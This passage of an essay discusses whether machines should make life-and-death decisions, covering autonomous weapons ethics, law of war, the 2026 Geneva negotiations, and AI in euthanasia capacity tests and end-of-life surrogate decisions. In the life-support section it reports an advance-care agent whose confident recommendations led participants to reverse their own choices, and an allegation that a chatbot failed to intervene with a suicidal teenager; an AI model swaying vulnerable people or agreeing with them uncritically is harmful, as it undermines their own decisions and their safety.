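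Arkin could be right that machines would kill fewer civilians in each attack, but total civilian deaths could still rise if armies attacked more often. If machines killed 40% fewer civilians per attack but the army attacked twice as often, civilian deaths would rise by 20% (0.6 × 2 = 1.2). This worry is realistic. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites reports that AI-recommended targets let the United States strike Iran at an unprecedented pace in 2026, although the weapons used did not choose their own targets.

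### Dignity, and the man holding up his trousers

In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that there could be reason to ban autonomous weapons even if they saved lives. If it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, he argued, no other consideration can justify it. He wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over life and death. The report called on states to suspend the testing, production and use of these weapons until they had agreed on an international framework.

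Heyns developed the argument in 2016. He wrote that an algorithm treats the people in front of it as targets, not as unique human beings who might have met a different fate. They also have no person on the other side whose humanity they can appeal to.

George Orwell gives a good example of what Heyns had in mind. As a volunteer in the Spanish Civil War, he had in his sights an enemy soldier who was running along a trench half dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, because the man suddenly looked like a fellow creature. The man was a lawful target, and a machine that obeyed the laws of war would have killed him.

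This is a real loss, and Arkin's proposal cannot easily avoid it. His machine would kill fewer people whom the law protects than soldiers do, but it would also spare fewer people whom the law allows it to kill. A programmer could tell it to spare anyone holding up his trousers, but could hardly foresee every sight that might make a soldier decide not to shoot. Nobody knows how often soldiers show this kind of mercy, or whether the enemies they spare outnumber the civilians they murder.

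Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School, gave a more legal version of the argument in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). He argued that human rights law and the laws of war imply a duty not to give machines the authority to start using lethal force. In his view, a human must judge in each case whether the killing is legitimate, and killing without that judgment is arbitrary, much like executing a prisoner without a trial.

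In *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?* (2016), the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubted that dignity has much bearing on whether a human or a machine decides to kill, because older weapons treat their victims no better than autonomous ones do. A landmine kills whoever steps on it. The crew of a bomber at 10,000 metres cannot consider the people below as individuals, and those people cannot appeal for mercy.

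Defenders of Heyns can reply that a human at least chose the bomber's target, whereas a commander who releases an autonomous weapon doesn't choose who will die. This doesn't help much, because a soldier who lays a mine doesn't choose either. The defenders could also say that mines are wrong for the same reason. Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, but largely because the mines kept killing and maiming civilians for decades after wars ended. And a principle that ruled out every weapon whose user cannot see the victim would rule out most artillery.

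A machine may even show more regard for dignity than a human does. Suppose a conscript is walking along a road with his rifle. In one case, an officer ten kilometres away orders artillery fire on the road without knowing the conscript is there. In another, an autonomous drone checks that he is armed and isn't surrendering before it attacks. If dignity requires somebody or something to take account of him as an individual, the drone has come closer to meeting that requirement than the officer. Heyns would say that a program's checks are not the right kind of attention, but the officer paid the conscript none.

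Birnbacher's argument is the stronger one for ordinary battle. Soldiers may lawfully kill enemy fighters because of their status, even when those fighters are asleep. The law of war therefore never entitled a conscript to an individual hearing, and Asaro's comparison with a court fails. The comparison suits policing much better. A police officer may shoot to kill only if it is necessary to protect life from a particular person at that moment, so somebody has to consider whether a suspect with a knife might still put it down. Heyns's argument gives a strong reason to keep autonomous weapons out of policing, and Asaro's gives a strong reason to require a human decision before a state kills a named person far from any battlefield.

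### Respect for an enemy

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow tried to find a version of the objection that would also apply in battle. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he admitted that the ethical case for autonomous targeting was stronger than critics usually allowed, at least in restricted settings, but he still thought something was wrong with it.

Sparrow started from Thomas Nagel's idea that even killing in war must be a relation between persons. A soldier who shoots at a gunner responds to what the gunner is doing, and could in principle justify the shot to him. A civilian nearby has done nothing to justify a shot, so on this account soldiers must not aim at her. If a robot kills, nobody stands in this relation to the victim.

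The argument that autonomous weapons disrespect the people they kill depends on who does the killing, as Sparrow pointed out. If the robot is only a tool, the commander who launches it kills the enemy, as he would with a cruise missile, so the killing is still something one person does to another. In that case, Sparrow argued, whether the weapon shows disrespect depends largely on convention, that is, on what people take such a death to express. Many people feel that sending machines to kill human beings treats the victims as vermin. Sparrow thought this was enough to justify a ban, though he accepted that it was a weaker basis than critics had supposed.

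Today's weapons are tools in the relevant sense, so the argument that matters is the one from convention, that people regard killing by autonomous weapons as an insult. This argument has some force. The laws of war already forbid mutilating dead soldiers, and few people object, even though mutilation doesn't hurt the dead and cultures differ on what insults a corpse. But conventions change. If every army used autonomous weapons for thirty years, people might come to find them no more insulting than artillery, and their use would then have removed this reason for banning them.

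Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), located the fault in the machine's reasons. They imagine a racist who longs to murder members of a certain ethnic group. His country goes to war against them for a just cause, he enlists, and he kills only lawful targets. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to the front, although he never breaks a rule, because he kills for the wrong reasons. A machine has no moral reasons at all. So even if its choices were identical to a good soldier's, they argue, those choices would be deficient in at least one respect. (Their paper also argues that machines cannot replicate moral judgment in the first place, which is close to the general claim that some acts need human feeling and conscience.)

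The comparison with the racist is less useful than it seems, because part of the unease about him comes from what he might do when nobody is watching, and a machine without hatred doesn't carry that risk. A commander can also have good reasons for releasing a machine, just as she can for firing a missile, which has no reasons of its own. Even if the defect is real, the phrase "in at least one respect" leaves room for other considerations to outweigh it, such as the machine's accuracy in sparing civilians, which would probably matter more to them than its motives.

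### The responsibility gap

A *responsibility gap* arises when no human can fairly be held responsible for a harm because a machine made the choice. Andreas Matthias named the problem in a 2004 article about machines that learn. Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007).

Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. If a pilot had done this, a court could try him for a war crime. Sparrow considered whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be blamed instead. The programmers may have warned that the system could choose badly, and the more it learns for itself, the less its choices can be attributed to them. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose this target and could not have predicted it. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot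 suffer. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be held responsible. He thought a war could be just only if somebody could be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he considered it wrong to use such weapons.

The weakest step is the one about the commander. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even though she didn't choose which one. A commander who releases a weapon he knows is unpredictable has likewise taken a risk with other people's lives. *Warfare* makes a similar point, that a human operator still decided to use the weapon and may be a better candidate for blame than the weapon itself. But it concedes that blaming that first decision for an unpredictable act may seem unfair.

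Blaming the commander would be unfair if the weapon had a long and excellent record and he followed every instruction. But people already die in wars without anyone being to blame, as when a shell with a hidden defect lands on a school even though the factory and the gunners took proper care. Sparrow could answer that the aircraft chose to attack, whereas the shell only malfunctioned. That distinction matters less to the families of the dead than whether anybody was careless and whether the army will prevent more such deaths.

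The responsibility gap is more serious in criminal law. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a prosecutor may be unable to prove either against a commander who was only reckless. States could narrow the gap by making it a crime to release an autonomous weapon recklessly, and by requiring that the responsible commander be named before each mission. States already owe compensation for violations by their forces. The gap is therefore a better argument for new liability rules than for a ban.

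Even when a culprit can be identified, little blame may follow, as with Robodebt. An army may know exactly which soldier fired and never prosecute him. It may also never learn what he did if other soldiers stay silent, like the Marines who would not report a comrade. An autonomous weapon could at least keep a log of what it detected and why it fired, although the army that owned the log might not want to show it to anyone.

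### What the law of war asks of people

No treaty specifically forbids autonomous weapons, but the laws of war apply to them as they do to rifles. These rules are also called international humanitarian law, and three of them matter most here:

- **Distinction** requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage that the attackers anticipate.
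- **Precaution** requires attackers to do everything feasible to check their targets, to choose methods that spare civilians, and to call off an attack if it becomes clear that it would break the other rules.

The 1977 treaty that sets out these rules in detail, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, addresses its main duties of precaution to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Its drafters had people in mind. The United States never joined the treaty, but its Defense Department agrees in its law of war manual that the duties fall on persons and not on weapons. There is little dispute about this point. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed the fact that the draft text under discussion in Geneva still recognised that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". (Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of groups that campaign for a treaty.)

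States disagree about what the duty requires a person to do. Suppose a commander releases a drone at noon to attack any military truck on a road she knows is free of civilians. At two o'clock, a bus full of evacuees pulls in beside a truck. Her judgment about proportionality was sound at noon, but the drone attacks on the basis of it even though the facts have changed. The longer the weapon searches and the larger the area it covers, the less she can know at launch about the people it will kill.

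Many states therefore want a rule requiring *meaningful human control* over each use of force. The phrase is popular partly because it has no agreed meaning. In Jungherr and colleagues' summary of the literature, the human must be able to understand what the system is doing, monitor it, step in when something goes wrong, and bear responsibility for the result. Being formally part of the process isn't enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a guardian of the laws of war, proposed more concrete rules in 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and all those that target people. It would limit the rest by type of target, area, length of operation and situation, for example by keeping them away from places with civilians.

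These limits would handle the case of the evacuees' bus better than having a human approve each shot after a glance at a screen. They would also allow weapons like Phalanx, the US Navy's automatic gun for shooting down incoming missiles. *Warfare* gives Phalanx as an example of a system that reacts far faster than any human can. Phalanx does not raise the dignity problem when it fires at a missile, because the target is not a person.

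American policy sets a looser standard. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in November 2012 and updated in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a human approve each target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, though the department can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Human-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack are exempt from review.

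The difference between "control" and "judgment" is bigger than it looks, because an engineer, a general and a lawyer can all exercise judgment years before the drone takes off, while control has to last at least until it is too late to turn the drone back. The American wording is defensible for a weapon that does a narrow, well-tested job. But for a drone that searches a city for people to kill, it would allow the last relevant human judgment to come long before the first victim enters the street.

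### Nuclear launch

The same governments accept a much stricter rule for nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 said the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

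These statements are political promises, and they cover different steps. The American and Chinese leaders spoke only of the decision, whereas the 2022 policy also covers the information on which a president would base it. Automating the information may be more dangerous. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because he did not believe that anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He had no power to launch a strike. If the warning had gone straight to the leaders who did, a human would still have made the launch decision, as the 2024 rule requires, but the danger would have been greater.

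Arkin's argument does not apply to nuclear launch. He would let machines replace soldiers once they had a better record, but nobody can compile a record of decisions to start a nuclear war. A simulation can show how a program behaves in crises its designers imagined, but a single mistake in any other crisis could kill millions of people. Even those who care only about results therefore have good reason to insist that a human decide whether to launch. This is also one of the few decisions where slowness is an advantage, since an extra ten minutes may reveal that a warning of incoming missiles was false.

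### Thirteen years in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the members held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. They then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts.

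The group's mandate expanded slowly. The 2021 mandate, quoted in a UN (2022) document, was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In the UN (2026) transcript of the group's last session, the chair described the task under the 2023 mandate as formulating "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature". This meant the experts were to draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

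By late 2025, many governments thought the draft was good enough to negotiate on. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that 42 states had said they were ready to begin, and that 156 had supported a resolution on the subject in the UN General Assembly. In a working paper submitted that November (UN, 2025), some member states called the text a "sufficient basis" for completing the group's work. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as a definition of the weapons and a first step towards treaty talks. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) described it as heavily watered down. Løvold writes for a newsletter that favours a treaty, but his account of the conference that followed is the most detailed.

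That conference, the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, opened on 16 November 2026 with a dispute over the rights of observers, in which Russia held up the agenda (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. They and their supporters argued that the existing laws of war were not written for automated targeting decisions. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such an instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service Jurist.

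The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia argued that existing law covers these weapons and raised procedural objections. It also pointed to an earlier paper in which it had asked the talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

Most of the bargaining was about single words. According to Løvold, a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday somebody proposed a "framework protocol", but nobody seemed to know what that meant. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the wording was still "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions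 and restrictions", and both were removed by half past three. The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The experts will do this in 2027 and 2028, and the members will decide only afterwards whether the result will be binding. The presiding Swiss ambassador called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Three days later its president, Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

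The Swiss have a small point, because the wording has advanced. In 2021 the task was to elaborate "possible measures", in 2023 the elements of an instrument, and now the instrument itself. But the weapons are developing much faster than the wording, and at the end of 2028 Russia or the United States can still refuse to make the instrument binding.

Russia is right that the laws of war already apply, but they may not be clear enough. Governments that all accept proportionality still disagree about whether a commander may release a drone for ten minutes or ten days. A treaty could settle such questions, but compliance would be hard to verify, a problem the majority says less about. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but a drone that waits for approval may differ from one that doesn't by a single software setting. A government that suspects its enemy of changing that setting has a reason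 to do the same.

The majority could leave the Convention and write a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of the ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997. This would avoid the veto, but the states most likely to build autonomous weapons would probably stay out. The treaty would still bind its members and might make the weapons less socially acceptable, which would matter a good deal if Sparrow is right that respect depends on social convention.

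### What people in nine countries think

Public opinion has some bearing on this dispute because of the Martens clause, a treaty provision from 1899. Under the clause, people in war remain protected by the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. Campaigners often cite it against autonomous weapons, but lawyers disagree about how much it requires.

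Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 adults online through the polling company Ipsos between January and March 2026, with 1,000 in each of nine countries. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). Three uses were non-lethal, such as finding safe evacuation routes, and three were lethal. Within each set, the machine's role grew from analysis to acting alone. The lethal use in which the machine acted alone, a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention", was the least popular in every country. However, its average score fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain.

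The survey also asked whether people agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. The average answers to the two questions are hard to reconcile:

| Country | Machines should never decide life and death without human control (1–7) | A defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention is appropriate (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 3.89 |
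| Germany | 6.17 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 4.22 |
| United States | 6.05 | 4.31 |
| France | 6.12 | 4.42 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 4.87 |
| China | 5.49 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.06 |

Some respondents may think that whoever switches the system on controls it, which is roughly the American government's position. Others may have pictured tanks or drones when they read "enemy units". Some may have been more forgiving because the system was defensive, and respondents would probably have rated an attacking weapon lower. Many people also agree with almost any principle that sounds decent, then don't apply it to the next question.

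Across all six uses together, the attitude most strongly associated with support was a belief that AI benefits society. Respondents who scored one standard deviation higher on this belief, a typical difference between respondents, were 0.63 points more supportive. The same difference in willingness to use military force went with 0.23 points more support. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no association with support (−0.02). For the fully autonomous lethal system, such opposition went with 0.17 points less support, but the association with belief in AI's benefits was still more than four times as strong (0.74). Oddly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use (0.13). The researchers suggest that some of them may want their own army to have the technology because they fear what an enemy will do with it.

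These are correlations from a single survey, so they don't show that liking AI causes anyone to accept armed robots. The samples left out Russia, Israel and Ukraine, where people have more reason to have thought about the matter. The share of respondents who said they could not judge any of the six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France, and these respondents tended to be more opposed to lethal autonomy than those who answered. The researchers estimated the missing answers for their main analysis, but the averages in the table leave out those estimates, so they may make the public look a little more permissive than it is.

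Even so, the survey is a problem for anyone who bases a complete ban on the Martens clause. The clause appeals to public conscience, and the public seems to object to the idea of machines that kill but to tolerate a particular machine that defends the country. The survey gives more support to the ICRC's approach, which would forbid some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. It also bears on Sparrow's argument from convention, since people who already accept the defence system presumably don't all regard it as an insult to the enemy.

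Heyns's claim is different because neither a survey nor a complete record of every attack could settle it. If the machines killed only enemy fighters for ten years, and all 9,000 respondents approved, he could still have said that killing the fighters this way wronged them. Rebutting his claim takes an argument, and Birnbacher's comparison with the bomb is still the best one available.

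## Euthanasia and life support: which steps need a human?

A patient who requests euthanasia, unlike the target of an autonomous weapon, has asked to die. If she understands her request and nobody has pressured her into it, a machine that helped her would not be killing her against her will. The hard part is finding out whether both conditions are met.

In *euthanasia*, a doctor ends the patient's life at her request, and in *assisted suicide*, the patient performs the last act herself. The law usually divides both processes into six steps. The patient makes a request. Somebody tests her *mental capacity*, her ability to make this particular decision. Somebody judges whether she meets the law's other conditions, such as having an incurable illness, and a colleague gives a second opinion. The doctor or the patient then performs the lethal act, and an official body may review the case afterwards.

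### Who takes each step in the Netherlands and Canada

Dutch doctors have been able to end a life on request under a statute since 2002, and Canadian doctors since 2016. Both laws name the people who must take most of the steps:

| Step | Netherlands | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The patient | The patient, in writing, before an independent witness |
| Capacity and free choice | A doctor, who must be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered | A doctor or nurse practitioner |
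| Other conditions | The doctor, who must find unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement | The doctor or nurse practitioner, who must find a serious, incurable condition and suffering the patient finds intolerable |
| Second opinion | An independent doctor who has seen the patient | An independent doctor or nurse practitioner |
| Lethal act | The doctor, or the patient with the doctor's help | The doctor or nurse practitioner, or the patient |
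| Review | A regional committee that includes a lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist | Compulsory reports to the authorities, with closer checks in some provinces |

Both countries treat helping someone to die as a serious crime and make an exception for these professionals when they follow the procedure. Neither law mentions machines, but a hospital that let a program approve a patient and inject her would fall outside the exception.

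The law names professionals partly for their skill and partly so that someone can be punished. A doctor can estimate how an illness will develop, but many people without a medical licence could learn to give an injection. In heise online's *Sarco*, the German psychiatrist Thomas Pollmächer objects to AI screening for assisted suicide. The article also reports that German courts have sentenced doctors who did not check carefully enough that a patient had chosen freely. The second assessor is there in case the first is tired, too fond of the patient, or wrong.

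The Netherlands and Canada differ over whether death must be a last resort. In the Netherlands, the doctor and patient must agree that there is no reasonable alternative. Canada extended eligibility in 2021 to people whose natural death is not reasonably foreseeable (Pesut, Thorne and colleagues, 2026, *Assessors' decision-making regarding applicant eligibility for Track 2 medical assistance in dying*). These patients must seriously consider other ways to relieve their suffering but need not try them. A Dutch critic told a Canadian parliamentary committee in May 2026 that, as a result, patient choice overrides a doctor's professional judgment in Canada (Parliament of Canada, 2026).

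A program could check that a Canadian patient had received information about pain relief and counselling and had thought about both. But it is harder to see how a program could take the doctor's part in the Dutch rule, which requires two people to reach a conclusion together.

### Nitschke's two machines

Philip Nitschke, an Australian former doctor who campaigns for a right to die, has worked on machines for two different steps in euthanasia, the first of which gave the injection. In 1996 the Northern Territory became the first place in the world where a euthanasia statute took effect, and Nitschke connected patients there to a laptop running a program called Deliverance. Patients triggered the injection themselves by answering "Yes" to a series of questions, according to the Science Museum Group's *Euthanasia machine, Australia, 1995-1996*.

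Kissane, Street and Nitschke (1998), in *Seven deaths in Darwin*, report that seven patients formally used the law and four died under it before the federal parliament overturned it in 1997. In Prospect's *My appointment with Dr Death* (2025), Nitschke explained the machine by saying he did not want to be "some sort of executioner". He was too nervous to eat when he had lunch with his first patient, Bob Dent, on the day Dent died.

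The laptop took over very little judgment, because doctors, including a psychiatrist, had to approve each patient beforehand. The program's three questions worked better as a last chance to stop than as a test of mental competence, which is how Prospect describes them. A patient who had badly misunderstood her prognosis could have answered yes to all three.

The more serious criticism was of the humans involved. *Northern Territory*, a campaign group's document, quotes the psychiatrist David Kissane on a patient already being treated for depression. Kissane found that nobody had considered whether the dose was working, or whether a different drug or psychotherapy might help. He objected to using psychiatrists only as gatekeepers to euthanasia when they might have relieved the patient's suffering.

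With the Sarco, a capsule he designed later, Nitschke reversed the arrangement. The person inside presses the button, so a human performs the last act, but he wants software to decide whether she may. He described an online test that would give an access code to users who passed (Bateman, 2021, *The Sarco suicide pod aims to take assisted dying out of doctors' hands*). By January 2026 the plan had become a conversation with an avatar (Farrant, 2026, *The inventor of the 'suicide pod' says AI should decide*). If the avatar decides that the user has capacity, the capsule will work for 24 hours, and then she must take the test again. Nitschke says early versions of the software run, but nobody independent has validated them.

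The capsule's only known use was in September 2024, when a 64-year-old American woman with an immune disease died in it in a forest in the Swiss canton of Schaffhausen. Futurism reports that the AI test was not working at the time and that a Dutch psychiatrist assessed her instead.

Schaffhausen had warned that it would prosecute anyone involved, and police arrested those present. Florian Willet, who led the organisation that arranged the death, spent 70 days in custody. Prosecutors dropped the suspicion of homicide but kept a "strong suspicion" that he had incited and assisted suicide, according to Swissinfo's *After the first 'Sarco pod' death*. The health minister told parliament that the capsule broke product safety and chemicals law. Swissinfo doubts that those laws apply, because Switzerland's highest court had recently refused to apply the laws on medicines and narcotics to another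 assisted suicide.

The case was still open in mid-2026. The court let investigators examine a photographer's devices (Swissinfo, *Journalist data can be used to investigate suspicious Swiss suicide*). In June, prosecutors gained access to papers from a law firm that had advised Willet's organisation (Fehlmann 2026, *Staatsanwaltschaft darf Dokumente von Anwalt zu Sarco-Kapsel sichten*).

None of these objections concerned AI, and little in Swiss law would exclude it. *Assisted suicide*, a page from the Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences, gives the main conditions, which are that the person has capacity and performs the final act herself, and that the helper has no selfish motive. Doctors normally check capacity, partly because they have to prescribe the drug that assisted-suicide organisations use. The capsule needs no prescription, so it also removes the usual reason for a doctor to be there.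 If the Swiss want a human to test capacity, they would be wise to say so in a statute, but their government has said it sees no need for new rules.

### Can a machine test capacity?

To pass the usual capacity test, a patient must understand the relevant facts, appreciate that they apply to her, reason about them and express a choice. *Legal and Ethics Considerations in Capacity Evaluation for Medical Aid in Dying* (2024) argues that this test does not suit a decision to die, because doctors developed it for other medical decisions and lawmakers borrowed it without allowing for the difference. For example, a depressed woman may pass even if her illness makes her believe that her children would be better off without her.

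Nitschke's best argument for a machine is that psychiatrists disagree about the same patient. MacIntyre, Cockerill and colleagues (2023) support this point in *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision-making capacity assessments*. They report that doctors' own values influence their judgments of capacity, that doctors question the capacity of minority patients disproportionately often, and that there is no gold standard for checking who is right.

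Disagreement among psychiatrists also lets people shop for one who will approve. Suppose that each psychiatrist has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a certain patient who lacks capacity. If an organisation asked ten of them, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one approval would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The worry is realistic, since Nitschke told Prospect that he had searched all over Europe for someone to approve the first Sarco death. A single program would remove the choice of assessor, but only if it kept a record of failed attempts. Otherwise, a patient could retake the test until she learned what to say.

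A machine also has no inheritance to gain and doesn't get tired during a long shift. It would spare doctors a task that many find distressing, and it might spare a patient in pain weeks of waiting for an appointment. It may even be good at clinical assessment. ZI Mannheim's *Study provides initial evidence of AI's potential in psychopathological assessment* describes a study that compared ten language models with practising clinicians at turning a psychiatric interview into a structured assessment. The institute considers the results promising, but says that studies with real patients are needed before any clinical use.

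The most important argument for a human assessor is that a request to die may be a plea for help. A man who says he wants to die may mean that he is in pain at night, or that his wife is exhausted and he feels guilty. A good doctor asks about this and tries to help, by changing the drugs or finding a carer, and some patients then withdraw the request. MacIntyre and colleagues also describe a capacity assessment as an intervention that itself affects the patient. An avatar that only decides whether the man is of sound mind could answer correctly and still do nothing about his pain or guilt.

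A program could ask about pain and guilt too, and some patients might admit to a screen what they would hide from a doctor. But somebody would need to act on the answers, and the program would have to avoid its tendency to agree with people, because an agreeable listener is the wrong assessor for somebody who wants permission to die. Farrant mentions a lawsuit in which the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT failed to intervene when their son discussed harming himself. No court has yet tested the allegation.

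Family pressure is harder to judge than Nitschke suggests. The software would not pressure anyone, but a son could still coach his mother before the test and sit just outside the camera's view. A doctor can send the son out of the room, come back on another day, and call the nurse who has known the mother for years. A machine could do some of this if it worked inside a hospital, but an online test taken at home could do little of it.

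Who builds the test also matters. Nitschke believes that any adult with capacity has a right to die, and his organisation would write the software that assesses capacity. An opponent of assisted dying could equally build a test that almost everybody fails. Psychiatrists also have opinions on assisted dying, but a patient's second assessor may disagree with the first, whereas every user of the program would face the same opinion.

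### Who should perform the last act?

Reserving the lethal act for a human is harder to justify than reserving the test of capacity. The necessary judgments should have been made before the act, and the patient may die in the same way whether a doctor or a motor presses the syringe. If the patient presses the button herself, that is also some evidence that she still wants to die. Israeli hospitals' plan for ventilator timers similarly separates a human decision from a mechanical act.

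Some opponents reply that a doctor who has to end a patient's life with her own hands will think harder beforehand. In most countries that allow assisted dying, including the Netherlands and Canada, the law does not oblige doctors to take part, so a refusal can act as a check. If several doctors who accept euthanasia in general cannot bring themselves to end one man's life, they may have noticed something that was not recorded on the forms.

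A doctor's ability to refuse to perform euthanasia protects patients, but erratically. She may refuse because the request worries her, or because she has never performed euthanasia and dreads it, and the patient may not be able to tell which. In a small town with one willing doctor, the patient's access depends on whether that doctor feels able to go through with it. If a machine performed the act, doctors who were uneasy about killing but had no doubts about the patient could assess him and leave the rest to the machine. They could still refuse to approve him.

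The stronger reason to require a human at the end is that people hesitate. A woman may say yes while gripping her sister's hand and looking at the door. A doctor who notices can put the equipment away and ask what is wrong, but if he misses it, nobody can correct the mistake. So the law should require a competent person to be present with the power to stop. Who or what moves the syringe matters much less. The 1996 laptop could have met this rule because Nitschke had to connect each patient to it. A capsule that unlocks after an online test would not meet it if the user were alone.

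### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

Many decisions about life support concern patients who can no longer say what they want. Doctors then usually ask relatives what the patient would have chosen. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies in which patients answered questions about hypothetical treatments while their relatives or other chosen stand-ins predicted the answers. The stand-ins were right 68% of the time.

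In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical aid called the *patient preference predictor*. Researchers would survey many people about which treatments they would want in various conditions, and record facts such as age, sex and religion. When a patient lost the capacity to make decisions, the program would use the answers of people like her to predict what she would most likely want.

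Predicting more accurately than the relatives may be easy for such a program, and is less impressive than it sounds. If 70 of every 100 patients in some group would refuse resuscitation, a program that always predicted refusal would be right 70% of the time, slightly more often than the stand-ins in the 2006 review. It would also be wrong about all 30 patients who wanted resuscitation.

Brian Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a *personalised* patient preference predictor in 2024, a language model adapted to the patient's own digital records. They argued that this was technically feasible and would serve her autonomy better than a survey of other people. Marchegiani objects that people could read any real evidence in those records for themselves. This objection is strong when the records are short and clear, but weaker when they contain forty years of correspondence, which an intensive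 care doctor could not read overnight.

A patient can also train a program deliberately while she is well. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) built an agent for *advance care planning*, in which people record the treatment they would want if they lost capacity. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* describes how fifteen people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, told the agent what they valued in daily life, what they wanted from care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to having only weeks to live while relatives argued. In each scenario, they decided whether they would want resuscitation and then saw the agent's recommendation. Their feedback went into the next round.

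Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%). But in nine of those 65, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and the participant then switched to its answer. The agent matched the participant's first choice in only 56 decisions, about 75%. Where participants switched, the agent may have helped them see what their values implied, as one woman suggested when she said it gave her words for what she was feeling. Or it may have persuaded them with a few confident paragraphs. If the same agent spoke for a patient in a coma, she could not agree with its answer or object to it.

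The 75% is not directly comparable to the 68% for stand-ins, because the study was small and asked different questions, and the agent had just received a list of each person's values. The agent ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed, so a current one would probably do better.

Participants disagreed about where they wanted a human. One trusted the agent because she had trained it, but wanted someone to witness the process, which felt "so cold" with only herself and a bot. Another agreed with the agent in four of the five scenarios but thought a decision about life support was too painful for a bot to make. A third trusted only doctors. But a woman who expected doctors to resuscitate her whatever she wanted said she would prefer the bot, and a man recalled that his mother had asked for a quiet death and that, in the panic of her last hours, he had told the doctor the wrong thing.

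One mother chose resuscitation in most scenarios even though she knew it seldom works. Her husband had died, and she wanted her children to know that they had tried. Perhaps no relative would guess this reason, and a program that looked only for the treatment she wanted for her own sake would miss it too. She could explain it to either the agent or her children.

Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, asks what would make an AI surrogate fair. He notes that hospitals do not yet use AI surrogates, so the question is still about design. In American data, Black patients have do-not-resuscitate orders less often than white patients. A program that learned this pattern might use a Black patient's race to predict that she wants resuscitation. Forcing the program to recommend these orders equally often for both groups could be worse, since some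 of the difference may reflect what patients want.

Ahmad also argues that the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. If the program wrongly recommends against resuscitation, a patient who wanted to live dies. If it wrongly recommends resuscitation, doctors and relatives can usually think again. He would have designers penalise the first mistake more heavily. Let *p* be the probability that the patient would refuse resuscitation, and suppose that wrongly withholding it is *c* times as bad as wrongly giving it. Withholding it then does less expected harm only if

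(1 − *p*) × *c* < *p*, which means *p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

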